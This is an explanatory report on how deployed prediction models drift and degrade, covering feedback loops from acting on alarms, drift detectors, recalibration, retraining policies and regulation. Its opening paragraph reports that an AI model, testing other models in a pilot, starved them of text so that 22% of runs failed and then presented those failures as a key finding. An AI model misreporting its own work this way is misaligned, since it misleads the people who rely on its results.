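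Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because someone would have to find and fix the remaining faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch repeated the assessment in November with the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of overall benchmark performance. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard.

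Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Because the test leaves out tasks that models can already do, the 65% figure understates how much of Epoch's work they could take over. The test is also a weak guide to other workplaces, since it has so few tasks and they all come from one organization.

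### Alarms that prevent the event

Performativity is the effect of a model's predictions on the outcomes it predicts. Udell points out that weather forecasts don't have this problem, because a forecast doesn't change the weather. A forecast of storm deaths would change the number of deaths if people read it and left town.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 80%, and 53% of its alarms are correct. Doctors then see the alarms, treat every flagged patient, and prevent 40 of the 80 from deteriorating. The records now show 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 flagged and 20 unflagged. Measured sensitivity has fallen to 40 out of 60, or 67%, and the share of correct alarms to 40 out of 150, or 27%. If the model gives only two scores, high and low, its AUROC has fallen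 from 0.86 to 0.77. All three measures fell even though the model did not change and its alarms helped doctors protect 40 patients.

More generally, if treatment averts a share e of the flagged events,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{80(1-e)}{80(1-e)+20}, \qquad \text{share of correct alarms} = \frac{80(1-e)}{150}.$$

| Flagged events averted | Patients who deteriorate | Measured sensitivity | Alarms that look correct |
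|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 53% |
| 25% | 80 | 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 60 | 67% | 27% |
| 75% | 40 | 50% | 13% |
| All | 20 | 0% | 0% |

When a model's alarms lead to treatment, the model appears less accurate as the treatment becomes more effective. A perfect treatment would prevent the outcome in every patient the model flagged, so every alarm would look false and the only remaining cases would be ones the model missed.

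This is concept drift that the model has caused. The same kinds of patient arrive, but those with high scores now have better outcomes. A fall in accuracy after release can therefore mean either that the model is out of date or that using its predictions has improved outcomes. The veterans' risk score in 2019 is a possible example.

### Retraining on patients the model helped

The hospital may mistake the fall in accuracy for ordinary drift and retrain the model on the new records. In those records, 27% of the flagged group deteriorated, so the new model predicts a 27% risk for patients whose risk without treatment is 53%. If the hospital raises an alarm only above 30%, these patients no longer trigger one. Doctors stop giving them extra treatment, and the number of events rises back to 80.

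Retraining on those records raises the estimate back to 53%, and the alarms return. The model could keep switching this way indefinitely, because no estimate can match the rate that results from it. Any estimate above 30% leads to treatment and an observed rate of 27%, while any estimate below 30% leads to no treatment and a rate of 53%.

Perdomo and colleagues studied such loops mathematically in 2020 and called the subject performative prediction. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use the model with settings θ. A model θ* is stable if retraining on the data it has produced gives the same model again:

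$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(\theta^{*})}\big[\ell(h_\theta(X),Y)\big].$$

They proved that, for well-behaved loss functions, repeated retraining settles on such a model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the predictions. The hospital's alarm breaks this condition because a tiny change in predicted risk, from just above 30% to just below, takes treatment away from the whole group.

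This is also a failure of construct validity. Doctors want to know a patient's risk if they do nothing extra, but the records show the risk after whatever care the patient received. The two are the same for untreated patients, but the recorded risk is too low for treated patients, with the largest error where treatment helps most.

If treatment is effective enough, the retrained model can even rank the patients in most danger as the safest. In the example, 2.4% of unflagged patients deteriorate, so treatment would have to prevent about 96% of deteriorations among flagged patients before the order reversed. That is unlikely across a whole group, but it can happen with particular conditions. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors had known that these patients were in danger and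 sent them straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made those patients look safe. In this case, the distortion in the data came from doctors acting on their own predictions rather than from an earlier model.

### Predictions that make themselves true

When acting on a prediction makes the predicted event more likely, the model's accuracy rises even if people are harmed. Suppose a model predicts which of 200 patients with brain injuries will die. It marks 100 as hopeless, but it is no better than a coin flip, because with full treatment half of the marked patients and half of the unmarked patients would die. Doctors believe the model and withdraw treatment from the marked patients, so 90 of them die instead of 50, and the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 70%.

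Although the model has caused 40 deaths, the records now make it look good. Its predictions of death were right 90% of the time, and its AUROC has risen from 0.50 to 0.74. If it had given the marked patients a 90% risk and the others a 50% risk, it would have been perfectly calibrated. Retraining would not change it, so it is stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense.

Udell lists similar loops outside medicine. A parole board may hold a prisoner longer because the predicted risk of reoffending is high, and the prisoner can then lose the job and contacts that would have lowered that risk. A bank often lacks the evidence to correct a credit score that was too low, because it never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

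Predictive policing adds a proxy target, because police records include only the crimes that officers found, not all the crimes that took place. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and police record 30 in the district they patrol heavily and 10 in the other. A model trained on these records will recommend heavy patrols in the first district again next month, and its forecast of more recorded crime there will come true even if the extra patrols don't cause any crime.

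### What a comparison group can settle

Records collected after a model's release reflect both its accuracy and the effects of acting on its predictions. Separating the two requires observing similar cases in which nobody acted on the predictions. Udell recommends keeping a random group for whom the model makes no decisions, and considers randomized comparisons the most effective defence against feedback loops. In a hospital, the model could score every patient but show doctors its predictions for only a random half.

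The table gives the expected results for the two hypothetical models, with half of the patients in each group.

| Model and measure | Predictions hidden | Predictions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alarm: patients who deteriorate | 50 of 500 | 30 of 500 |
| Deterioration alarm: alarms that look correct | 53% | 27% |
| Brain-injury model: deaths | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Brain-injury model: predictions of death that look correct | 50% | 90% |

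For both models, judging by accuracy leads to the opposite conclusion from judging by patients' outcomes. The hidden half shows how accurate the model is under the old pattern of care, and comparing outcomes between the halves shows whether using the model helps. The hidden half can also provide retraining data that the alarms have not altered.

Such trials need many patients. With 500 in each group, a real drop from 50 events to 30 would miss statistical significance about one time in three. Doctors may also apply what they learn from visible alarms to patients whose alarms are hidden, which makes the model's effect look smaller. Randomizing whole wards reduces this problem but usually requires even more patients. If doctors already have good evidence that the alarms save lives, hiding them is hard to justify.

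A hospital can avoid that dilemma by running the model silently before release, which measures its accuracy before anyone acts on the scores. But a silent run can't show whether doctors would respond to the alarms or whether their response would help. Comparing outcomes before and after release includes the effect of their response, but also the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

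Flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat are a risky comparison group, because the doctors may have had good reason to think them less ill. A fixed threshold, such as the cutoff at rank 90 for high-risk veterans, offers a fairer comparison. Veterans ranked 89 are probably very similar to those ranked 90, so if outcomes improve abruptly at 90, the extra care is a likely cause. This comparison provides little evidence about how the care affects veterans ranked 99, whose risk is much higher. It also works only if nothing else in veterans' care changes at rank 90.

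## Detecting drift and repairing a model

Comparing a model's recent predictions with what happened is the direct way to find out whether it has got worse, but outcomes often arrive late. The VA has to wait 90 days to check a veteran's risk score. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates how a delay in receiving outcomes can keep a monitor from detecting drift. In the simulation, a classifier received 300 cases a day while the data drifted for about a month, and the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. None of the monitors that work without outcomes gave a reliable warning. A monitor that tracked the share of correct alarms worked if outcomes arrived at once, was several steps late if they took a week, and never fired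 if they took a month. The simulation lasted only about 33 days, so this monitor might have caught the decline in a longer one, but for mental-health outcomes a delay of a year is arguably more realistic than a month.

### Comparing old and new inputs

The simplest drift detectors ignore outcomes altogether. They compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch, usually from the training data, and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than a set amount. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts an input's values into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

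$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where p_i is the recent share in bin i and q_i the reference share. The usual alarm threshold is 0.2. At the hypothetical referral clinic, the share of clear-cut moles fell from 80% to 40%, which gives a PSI of 0.72 and an alarm. When the dermatologists changed their criteria instead, the photographs stayed the same, so the PSI would be zero.

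Other detectors use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between an input's old and new cumulative distributions, and raise an alarm if chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Another method is to train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, as researchers did with the emergency visits in Perth. If this classifier does much better than guessing, the inputs have changed.

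All of these can raise false alarms, especially when run every day. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 inputs and no drift. With 50 cases a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it did so on about 12 days, and with 300 it never did. The alarms depend on batch size largely because, with ten bins and no drift, PSI averages roughly 9/n for a batch of n cases. That average is 0.18 for a batch of 50, so small random differences are enough to cross the threshold.

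The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 and detected a 20-year shift in people's ages on up to 90% of days. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the inputs jointly, almost never detected the shift. A single test at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, so something in the set-up probably made false alarms too rare. Singh writes that making the thresholds stricter to adjust for the number of tests substantially reduced false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without this adjustment.

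A real change in the inputs may still be harmless. Nineteen inputs to the veterans' risk score shifted, yet a model trained without them declined just as much. Stable performance also doesn't show that the inputs are stable. In 2024, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that performance was a poor guide to whether the images had changed. Software such as *dashi* therefore measures changes in the data and in performance separately. Fernández-Narro and colleagues use it to map how far apart batches of data are, then train a model on each batch and test it on the others to see whether the distance affects performance.

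### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A second group of methods tries to estimate accuracy directly from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. If these are well calibrated, a model that assigns 95% to one answer and 70% to another should get 1.65 of the two right on average. The estimated accuracy for a batch is the average of these probabilities, and an alarm goes off when it falls below a chosen level.

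Suppose the mole classifier's confidence is 95% on clear-cut moles and 70% on borderline ones, matching its accuracy at the first clinic. The table compares the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy in the earlier examples.

| Change | Average confidence | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| More borderline moles | 80% | 80% |
| New criteria for borderline moles | 90% | 86% |
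| Both | 80% | 68% |

The method works under covariate shift but fails under concept drift, because the classifier's confidence stays the same when its answers become wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimates without labels (recorded outcomes) commonly assume that P(Y | X) has not changed. Label shift breaks that assumption too. For the hypothetical screening model, the estimated share of correct alarms would still be 90% after the base rate fell to 5%, when the true share was 32%.

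Calibration is itself a problem, because neural networks are often too confident. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each class, since rare classes make the overconfidence worse. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that distribution shift amplifies a model's biases and so makes its outputs less informative. It proposes combining those outputs with the predictions of a large general-purpose model and measuring how well the original model agrees with the combination. This can expose mistakes particular to one model, but if both models learned the dermatologists' old criteria, they will agree on the old answers.

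### Sequential tests on labelled errors

Once labels arrive, a monitor can count the model's mistakes, but it is hard to decide how many are too many. Someone who tests at the 5% level every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the tests are independent. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the model has got worse. Suppose the acceptable error rate is 10%. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, after each labelled case, multiplies it by

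$$1 + \lambda\,(e - 0.10),$$

where e is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1, the money grows by 90% after a mistake and shrinks by 10% after a correct answer. At an error rate of 10% these balance out, since 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. A theorem about fair bets then guarantees that the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 therefore triggers the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also frames monitoring as a sequential test, one that raises an alarm only if a model's error exceeds its normal level by too much.

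At the referral clinic, where the mole classifier's error rate doubled to 20%, this bet would typically reach 20 units after about 70 labelled moles. But the relation between photograph and diagnosis had not changed there, so retraining might not help. The new criteria at the first clinic did change that relation, but they raised the error rate only to 14%. At that rate the same bet slowly loses money, and even with λ = 0.4, an alarm would take nearly 400 moles. The test can therefore raise an alarm much sooner for a change in the mix of cases than for a change in the relation itself.

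Counting a model's errors also doesn't explain why they occur. A model whose alarms lead to effective treatment will appear to make more mistakes, and so will one that receives harder cases.

Some sequential monitors are designed not to raise an alarm over harmless shifts. *WATCH* (2025) applies this idea to prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. In one experiment on medical-spending data, the inputs changed after the 500th test case, but the intervals still contained the true value as often as intended. A standard monitor raised an alarm anyway, while a version that reweighted the old data to resemble the new data did not.

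### A comparison of detectors

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested several detectors on four kinds of simulated stream, with ten versions of each kind and 20,000 cases per stream. In two kinds, the rule linking inputs to labels changed halfway through. In the third, only the inputs changed, and in the fourth, nothing changed. The table gives the results at default settings, with delays counted in cases.

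| Detector | Uses | False alarms | Missed changes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | Errors | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 18% | 60% of the subtler rule changes | 56–5,320 |
| Page–Hinkley | Errors | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | Inputs | 0% | All rule changes | 1,000 |
| Oda's monitor | Inputs and labels | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

D3, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, missed every rule change because the inputs looked the same. The error-based detectors caught most rule changes but also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed.

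Oda's own monitor tries to identify the kind of shift. Let Z record whether a case is old or new. The information that the inputs and label together provide about Z splits into two parts:

$$I(Z; X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z; Y\mid X).$$

The first part measures how well the inputs alone distinguish old cases from new ones, and the second measures how much the label adds. Under pure covariate shift, the label adds nothing. Two classifiers provide the estimates, one with access to the labels and one without.

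This distinction affects whether retraining is worthwhile. After the larger rule change, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. After the change in inputs alone, it raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and required 2,000 labels. However, label shift also changes P(Y | X), so Oda's monitor would flag the model for retraining when correcting the base rate might be enough.

The perfect scores come from 40 monitored runs with simple simulated changes, and Oda designed the winning method. The monitor also needs labels to arrive promptly to detect rule changes quickly. When labels arrived 1,000 cases late, it detected these changes 1,000 cases later, though it could still detect changes in the inputs without delay.

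A larger benchmark found no such clear winner among ten error-based detectors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested them on 16 datasets, using errors from nine configurations of a simple model. ADWIN found the most changes but raised more false alarms, while DDM and Page–Hinkley signaled changes less readily and more slowly. Gradual changes were generally harder to detect than sudden ones.

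The ranking of detectors can also depend on which model's errors they monitor. In a preliminary comparison, Iovine and colleagues used a score that is higher when false alarms are rare, delays are short and few changes are missed. On the errors of a naive Bayes classifier, DDM scored 29.6 and CUSUM, another standard detector, scored 14.2. On the errors of a decision tree, DDM scored 1.1 and CUSUM scored 40.4. A published ranking is therefore weak guidance for someone with a different model, particularly since the main benchmark used every detector's default settings.

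### Reweighting old data for covariate shift

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the old labels are still correct, but the old data contain too many of some cases and too few of others. Importance weighting corrects this by counting each old case in proportion to

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Clear-cut moles are half as common at the referral clinic as in the old data, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Borderline moles are three times as common, so each gets a weight of 3. The weighted accuracy on the old data is 0.8 × 0.5 × 95% + 0.2 × 3 × 70% = 80%, the same as the accuracy at the referral clinic. Developers can also use these weights to train a new model, so that errors on borderline moles count more during training.

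Nobody can list the frequency of every possible photograph or long patient record. Dive into Deep Learning explains how to get the weights instead from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a case a 75% chance of being new, the odds are 3 to 1 and the weight is 3. This method needs no labels from the new setting.

When cases are weighted, a few with large weights can dominate the result. A standard measure of how many equally weighted cases the data are equivalent to is (Σw)²/Σw². For 1,000 old moles, 200 of them borderline, it is 500. If only 10 had been borderline, each of those 10 would need a weight of 60, and the 1,000 moles would be equivalent to about 28.

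If the old data contain no cases of some kind, p_old(x) is zero and the weight would have to be infinite. More fundamentally, there are no labelled examples of those cases to weight. The start-up that took its healthy blood samples from students had none from healthy older men, and reweighting the students' samples could not show what healthy older men's blood looks like. Similarly, FourCastNet could not have learned how a Category 5 cyclone behaves from reweighted examples of weaker storms. Developers often cap extreme weights to keep the calculation stable, but this doesn't supply the missing data. Oda's monitor has a separate category for cases where the old and new inputs barely overlap, and the recommendation there is to collect data.

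### Correcting base rates and collecting new labels

Under label shift, developers can estimate the new base rate without any new labels, provided that the model makes the same kinds of error as before. The hypothetical screening model flagged 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. If it now flags 14% of the public, the base rate φ must satisfy

$$0.14 = 0.9\,\varphi + 0.1\,(1-\varphi),$$

which gives φ = 5%. Since the odds of disease have fallen from 1:1 to 1:19, the developer divides the odds in every prediction by 19. A predicted risk of 90% becomes 32%, and one of 10% becomes 0.6%. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations, one for each class the model can predict.

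The method needs a reasonably accurate model. With a sample of 1,000 people, the standard error of the estimated base rate is about 1.4 percentage points. If the model flagged 60% of ill people and 40% of healthy ones, the standard error would be nearly 8 points, too large for an estimate of 5% to be useful. The estimate is also wrong if the model's error rates change. If disease in the general public is milder and the model catches only 70% of cases, it flags 13% of people and the estimated base rate is 3.75% instead of 5%. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) presents a sequential test, again in the form of a bet, to check a proposed correction as labels arrive.

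Neither kind of reweighting fixes concept drift, because the old labels don't reflect the new relation between inputs and labels. If that relation changes suddenly, Dive into Deep Learning recommends collecting new labels and training from scratch. If it changes slowly, a few more rounds of training on recent data may be enough. Regular retraining nearly halved the bed-forecast error in Perth. But retraining can make a model worse if the recent records reflect treatment that the model's alarms prompted.

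### How much recent data should recalibration use?

Recalibration takes less work than retraining. It leaves the model unchanged and fits a small correction that maps its scores to better probabilities, usually without changing their order much. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as scores increase.

Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested both on 40 million advertisements shown over ten days in October 2014. The task was to predict which ones people would click. Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2, on five days of data and tested them on the next four, then repeated this starting one day later. For comparison, Liu also trained the models on a random split of all ten days.

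The table compares the random split with the nearest later day in each round. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Model | AUROC: random split | AUROC: time split, first date | AUROC: time split, second date | Calibration error: random split | Calibration error: first date | Calibration error: second date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.746 | 0.732 | 0.746 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
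| DeepFM | 0.757 | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| DCN-v2 | 0.755 | 0.741 | 0.756 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

At the first split date, every model looked better under the random split than under the time split. Moving the date by one day eliminated the difference in AUROC, and only logistic regression still had a much larger calibration error under the time split. A single time split can therefore be misleading about how much a random split exaggerates performance. Part of the AUROC gap at the first date may have come from the time-split models having about a sixth less training data. The neural networks' calibration varied considerably when Liu retrained them with different random seeds, so their calibration figures deserve less weight.

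Liu recalibrated using data from the hours immediately before each test day. There were 36 recalibration attempts in total across the three later test days of each round, and Liu repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

| Hours of recent data | Attempts that increased calibration error, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15–18 |
| 3 | 16–20 |
| 6 | 13–17 |
| 12 | 3–5 |
| 24 | 9–11 |

Recalibrating on 12 hours worked better than on one mainly because the data was spread over more hours. When Liu took a sample the size of one hour's data but spread it over all 12 hours, it achieved 88% of the improvement. Recalibrating on six hours often failed because those hours were all in the evening and the next day was different. On the evening of 28 October, for example, the logistic regression predicted too few clicks, so Platt scaling raised its predictions. The next day, the model would have predicted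 slightly too many clicks even without the correction, and Platt scaling increased its calibration error from 0.54 to 1.12 points.

It is less clear why 24 hours did worse than 12. The additional data were older but also came from the night and morning, and the design can't separate the effects of age and time of day. The 12-hour figure shouldn't become a rule for other systems, because it comes from one ten-day log and the two rounds share most of their test days. The financial effect was also small, with six-hour recalibration changing profit in a simulated auction by between −0.21% and +0.26%.

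### Retraining only when the data drift

An organization can update a model when there is evidence of drift instead of on a schedule. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) simulated this with 1.35 million loans. They trained boosted trees on loans issued before 2010 to predict defaults, then tested four policies on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018. Their drift-triggered policy did nothing when the inputs had changed little. After a moderate change, it recalibrated the model if calibration had become poor, and after a large change, it retrained the model.

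| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Cost in assumed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 45 |
| Update after drift | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 12 |

The drift-triggered policy cost 73% less than yearly retraining, and its AUROC was 0.02 lower. Rahman and Tabassum call this loss modest, but it is nearly two-fifths of the 0.053 that yearly retraining gained over never updating. The drift-triggered policy also lost most of the improvement in calibration.

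Rahman and Tabassum calculated the 73% saving from assumed costs of five units for retraining and one for recalibration, not from measurements of money or staff time. The one retraining and two recalibrations they report should cost 7 units, but their total is 12. The total apparently includes the initial training, which they didn't count for the model that was never updated.

They also chose the drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they report the results, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. The simulation also seems to assume that the lender knows by the end of each year which of that year's borrowers will eventually default, which a real lender could not know. They did not test a policy that retrains once or twice on fixed dates, so the study can't show whether the drift signal helped or whether occasional retraining at almost any time would have done as well.

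Hospital data provide some support for updating a model when drift is detected. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) covers 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Its monitoring system detected shifts in patients' demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests without using outcomes. Updating the model after drift significantly improved its performance during the pandemic.

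### Robust training and broader pretraining

Developers can also try to make a model robust to drift before release. Many robust training methods divide the training data into groups, such as hospitals or years, and penalize models whose errors differ between groups. Others minimize the error in the worst group. These methods could discourage a model from relying on ink drawn around suspicious moles if doctors at only some hospitals had drawn it, but if doctors did so everywhere, comparing the groups would not reveal that the pattern was temporary.

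Robust training methods have generally not beaten ordinary training by much. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as specialized methods on seven image benchmarks. On the 2022 Wild-Time benchmark, methods designed for changing data did little to reduce the drop in performance on later data. These average results don't rule out a benefit when the training groups differ from each other in the same way that later data will differ from them, but robust training is not a dependable substitute for monitoring.

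Pretraining on broader data has produced larger gains, though not consistently. CLIP lost much less accuracy on the remade ImageNet test than a standard network did, but Holzinger and Colletti's pretrained image models did worse on later portraits than convolutional networks trained only on the portraits. One reason may be how closely the added data resembles the target data. In the cyclone experiments, data on strong cyclones from another ocean helped, but data on winter storms did not. In Toronto, performance also improved with transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on other data to the local setting.

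### Legal duties to monitor

A manufacturer may need new authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. If the FDA authorizes a predetermined change control plan in advance, the manufacturer can make the changes covered by the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that manufacturers of AI devices describe the planned changes, how they will develop and test them, and the changes' possible effects.

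The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that these recommendations are not binding, and that a device changed under a plan must remain safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to include monitoring in their plans and to carry out the changes exactly as described. A plan therefore makes it easier to respond to drift that the manufacturer foresaw, such as drift that calls for periodic retraining, than to unforeseen drift.

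The FDA's broader guidance on monitoring has taken longer. In January 2025 the agency published a draft on managing AI devices throughout their use, including after release, but it put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. In April 2026, according to MedTech Dive, the agency still planned to finish it. In August, the FDA asked for public comments on generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

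The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them. Providers must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and must use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. They must also report serious incidents. As in the United States, a provider doesn't need a new assessment for changes it specified at the initial one.

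These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

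## Engineering problem or scientific problem

The FDA's change plans and the AI Act's monitoring duties are both based on the assumption that developers can often repair a model whose performance declines. But a failure on new data may also mean that the model never learned what it was supposed to learn, in which case each update only postpones the next failure. Researchers have proposed several schemes for classifying such failures but haven't agreed on one. The same case can be classified differently under each scheme because researchers use them to answer different questions.

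### Competing classifications

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examined 283 reported failures of AI and data-driven systems from 2012 to 2021 and grouped them by what went wrong.

| Class | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data have no plausible connection to the target, or the necessary data do not exist | Inferring criminality from a person's face |
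| Engineering failures | Poor design, careless implementation or missing safeguards | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records as faulty |
| Post-deployment failures | Changing conditions, deliberate attacks or unforeseen uses | Police searching a face-recognition system with unsuitable photographs |
| Communication failures | False or misleading claims about a system | An "AI" accounting service that relied mostly on human accountants |

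Most drift would belong to the third class, which includes a lack of robustness to changing conditions. Yet Raji and colleagues put Epic's first sepsis model among the engineering failures, because its developers may not have tested it enough before release. Its billing-based definition of sepsis would also count as a design failure, since Raji and colleagues treat the choice of target as part of design. Its poor results at other hospitals look like a lack of robustness. The classes mostly reflect who could have prevented a failure and at what stage, which is more useful for assigning responsibility than for deciding on a repair.

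*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori et al., 2021) reviewed 107 papers on flawed evaluations and divided the flaws into problems of internal and external validity. Internal validity concerns a single benchmark, meaning one dataset with one way of scoring. External validity concerns whether progress on that benchmark carries over to other problems. For example, about 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training data, which is an internal flaw. When a pneumonia model fails at a second hospital because the equipment differs, the flaw is external. By the same logic, temporal leakage is an internal problem and drift is an external one.

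This division separates scores that were wrong even for their own dataset from scores that were right only for that dataset, but it doesn't identify which external failures retraining would fix. Researchers also often have little evidence about external validity. In a sample of 103 machine-learning papers, Liao and colleagues found that more than 65% tested on three datasets or fewer.

In *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020), Momin Malik traces the problems to four choices that come before any training: to quantify, to use probability models, to predict instead of explain, and to rely on cross-validation. Problems with an earlier choice affect everything after it. Choosing prediction over explanation, for instance, makes models "sensitive to changes and reactions", and a better test can't undo that. Malik still considers machine learning very likely the right approach for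 trying out the design of a system that sorts cases into given categories.

### Lasting truth and short-lived accuracy

Traditional regression, as Efron describes it, assumes that a stable relation underlies noisy data and tries to estimate it. Newton's second law is the ideal example of such a relation. Methods such as random forests and neural networks aim for accurate predictions and don't require such a relation to exist. Efron writes that traditional regression seeks long-term scientific truth, while these methods seek accuracy that is "possibly short-term".

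Accurate prediction is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because prediction is the easier task. Suppose someone has 25 measurements that vary around an unknown average with a variance of 1. The median of the 25 is a poor estimate of that average, with a squared error 57% larger than the mean's. But if the task is to predict the next measurement, most of the error comes from that measurement's own variation, and the median does only about 2% worse:

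$$\frac{1 + 1.57/25}{1 + 1/25} \approx 1.02.$$

Identifying which inputs matter is harder than predicting accurately. Efron analysed an idealized gene study in which a few genes differ between sick and healthy people and the rest are irrelevant. If the number of irrelevant genes grows a hundredfold, accurate prediction requires about ten times as many informative genes, while reliably identifying the informative ones requires about a hundred times as many. A model can therefore predict well from data that are far from sufficient to show why it works.

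*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares errors in machine learning with those behind psychology's replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to reappear when other researchers repeated the experiments. It argues that researchers must make assumptions about how the data arise, even when a model is highly accurate on a huge dataset. For example, shuffling the data before splitting them into training and test sets assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed.

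They also see "a confusion between engineering artifacts and scientific knowledge". A paper reporting that an algorithm reaches a certain accuracy on a certain benchmark contributes a tool. New data can't refute the result, because researchers rarely describe the population behind a benchmark precisely enough for anyone to sample it again. Readers who take the paper to mean that the algorithm is good at recognizing objects are relying on a broader claim that nobody has stated in a testable form.

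This criticism is right about many papers but doesn't apply to every benchmark result. Researchers who remade the ImageNet test tried to sample the same population again. The models' accuracy fell but their ranking largely held, which counted against the claim that accuracy carries over to a new sample and supported the claim that ranking does. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark performance predicts some forms of generalization. A benchmark can therefore contribute to scientific knowledge if researchers say beforehand which results should carry over and to which populations or data.

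### The case for maintenance

On the engineering view, a tool only has to work while people are using it. Efron writes that prediction methods can accept relationships that "need only remain valid until the next update". Hospitals regularly recalibrate their laboratory equipment without concluding that it is based on a mistake. Machine translation shows how far this approach can go. After decades of disagreement among researchers, systems built on little more than prediction from large collections of text prevailed over systems built on linguistic analysis.

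A simulation using 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital provides strong evidence for this view. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) forecast how many emergency patients would need a bed. They compared a model that they never updated with versions retrained at intervals from one week to three years.

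| Model | AUROC, 2019 | AUROC, 2024 | Bed error, 2019 | Bed error, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.852 | 0.799 | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| Retrained weekly | 0.851 | 0.838 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The model that was never retrained increasingly predicted too few admissions after 2022. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining over the five years and needed a quarter of the computing. One round of retraining took about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors.

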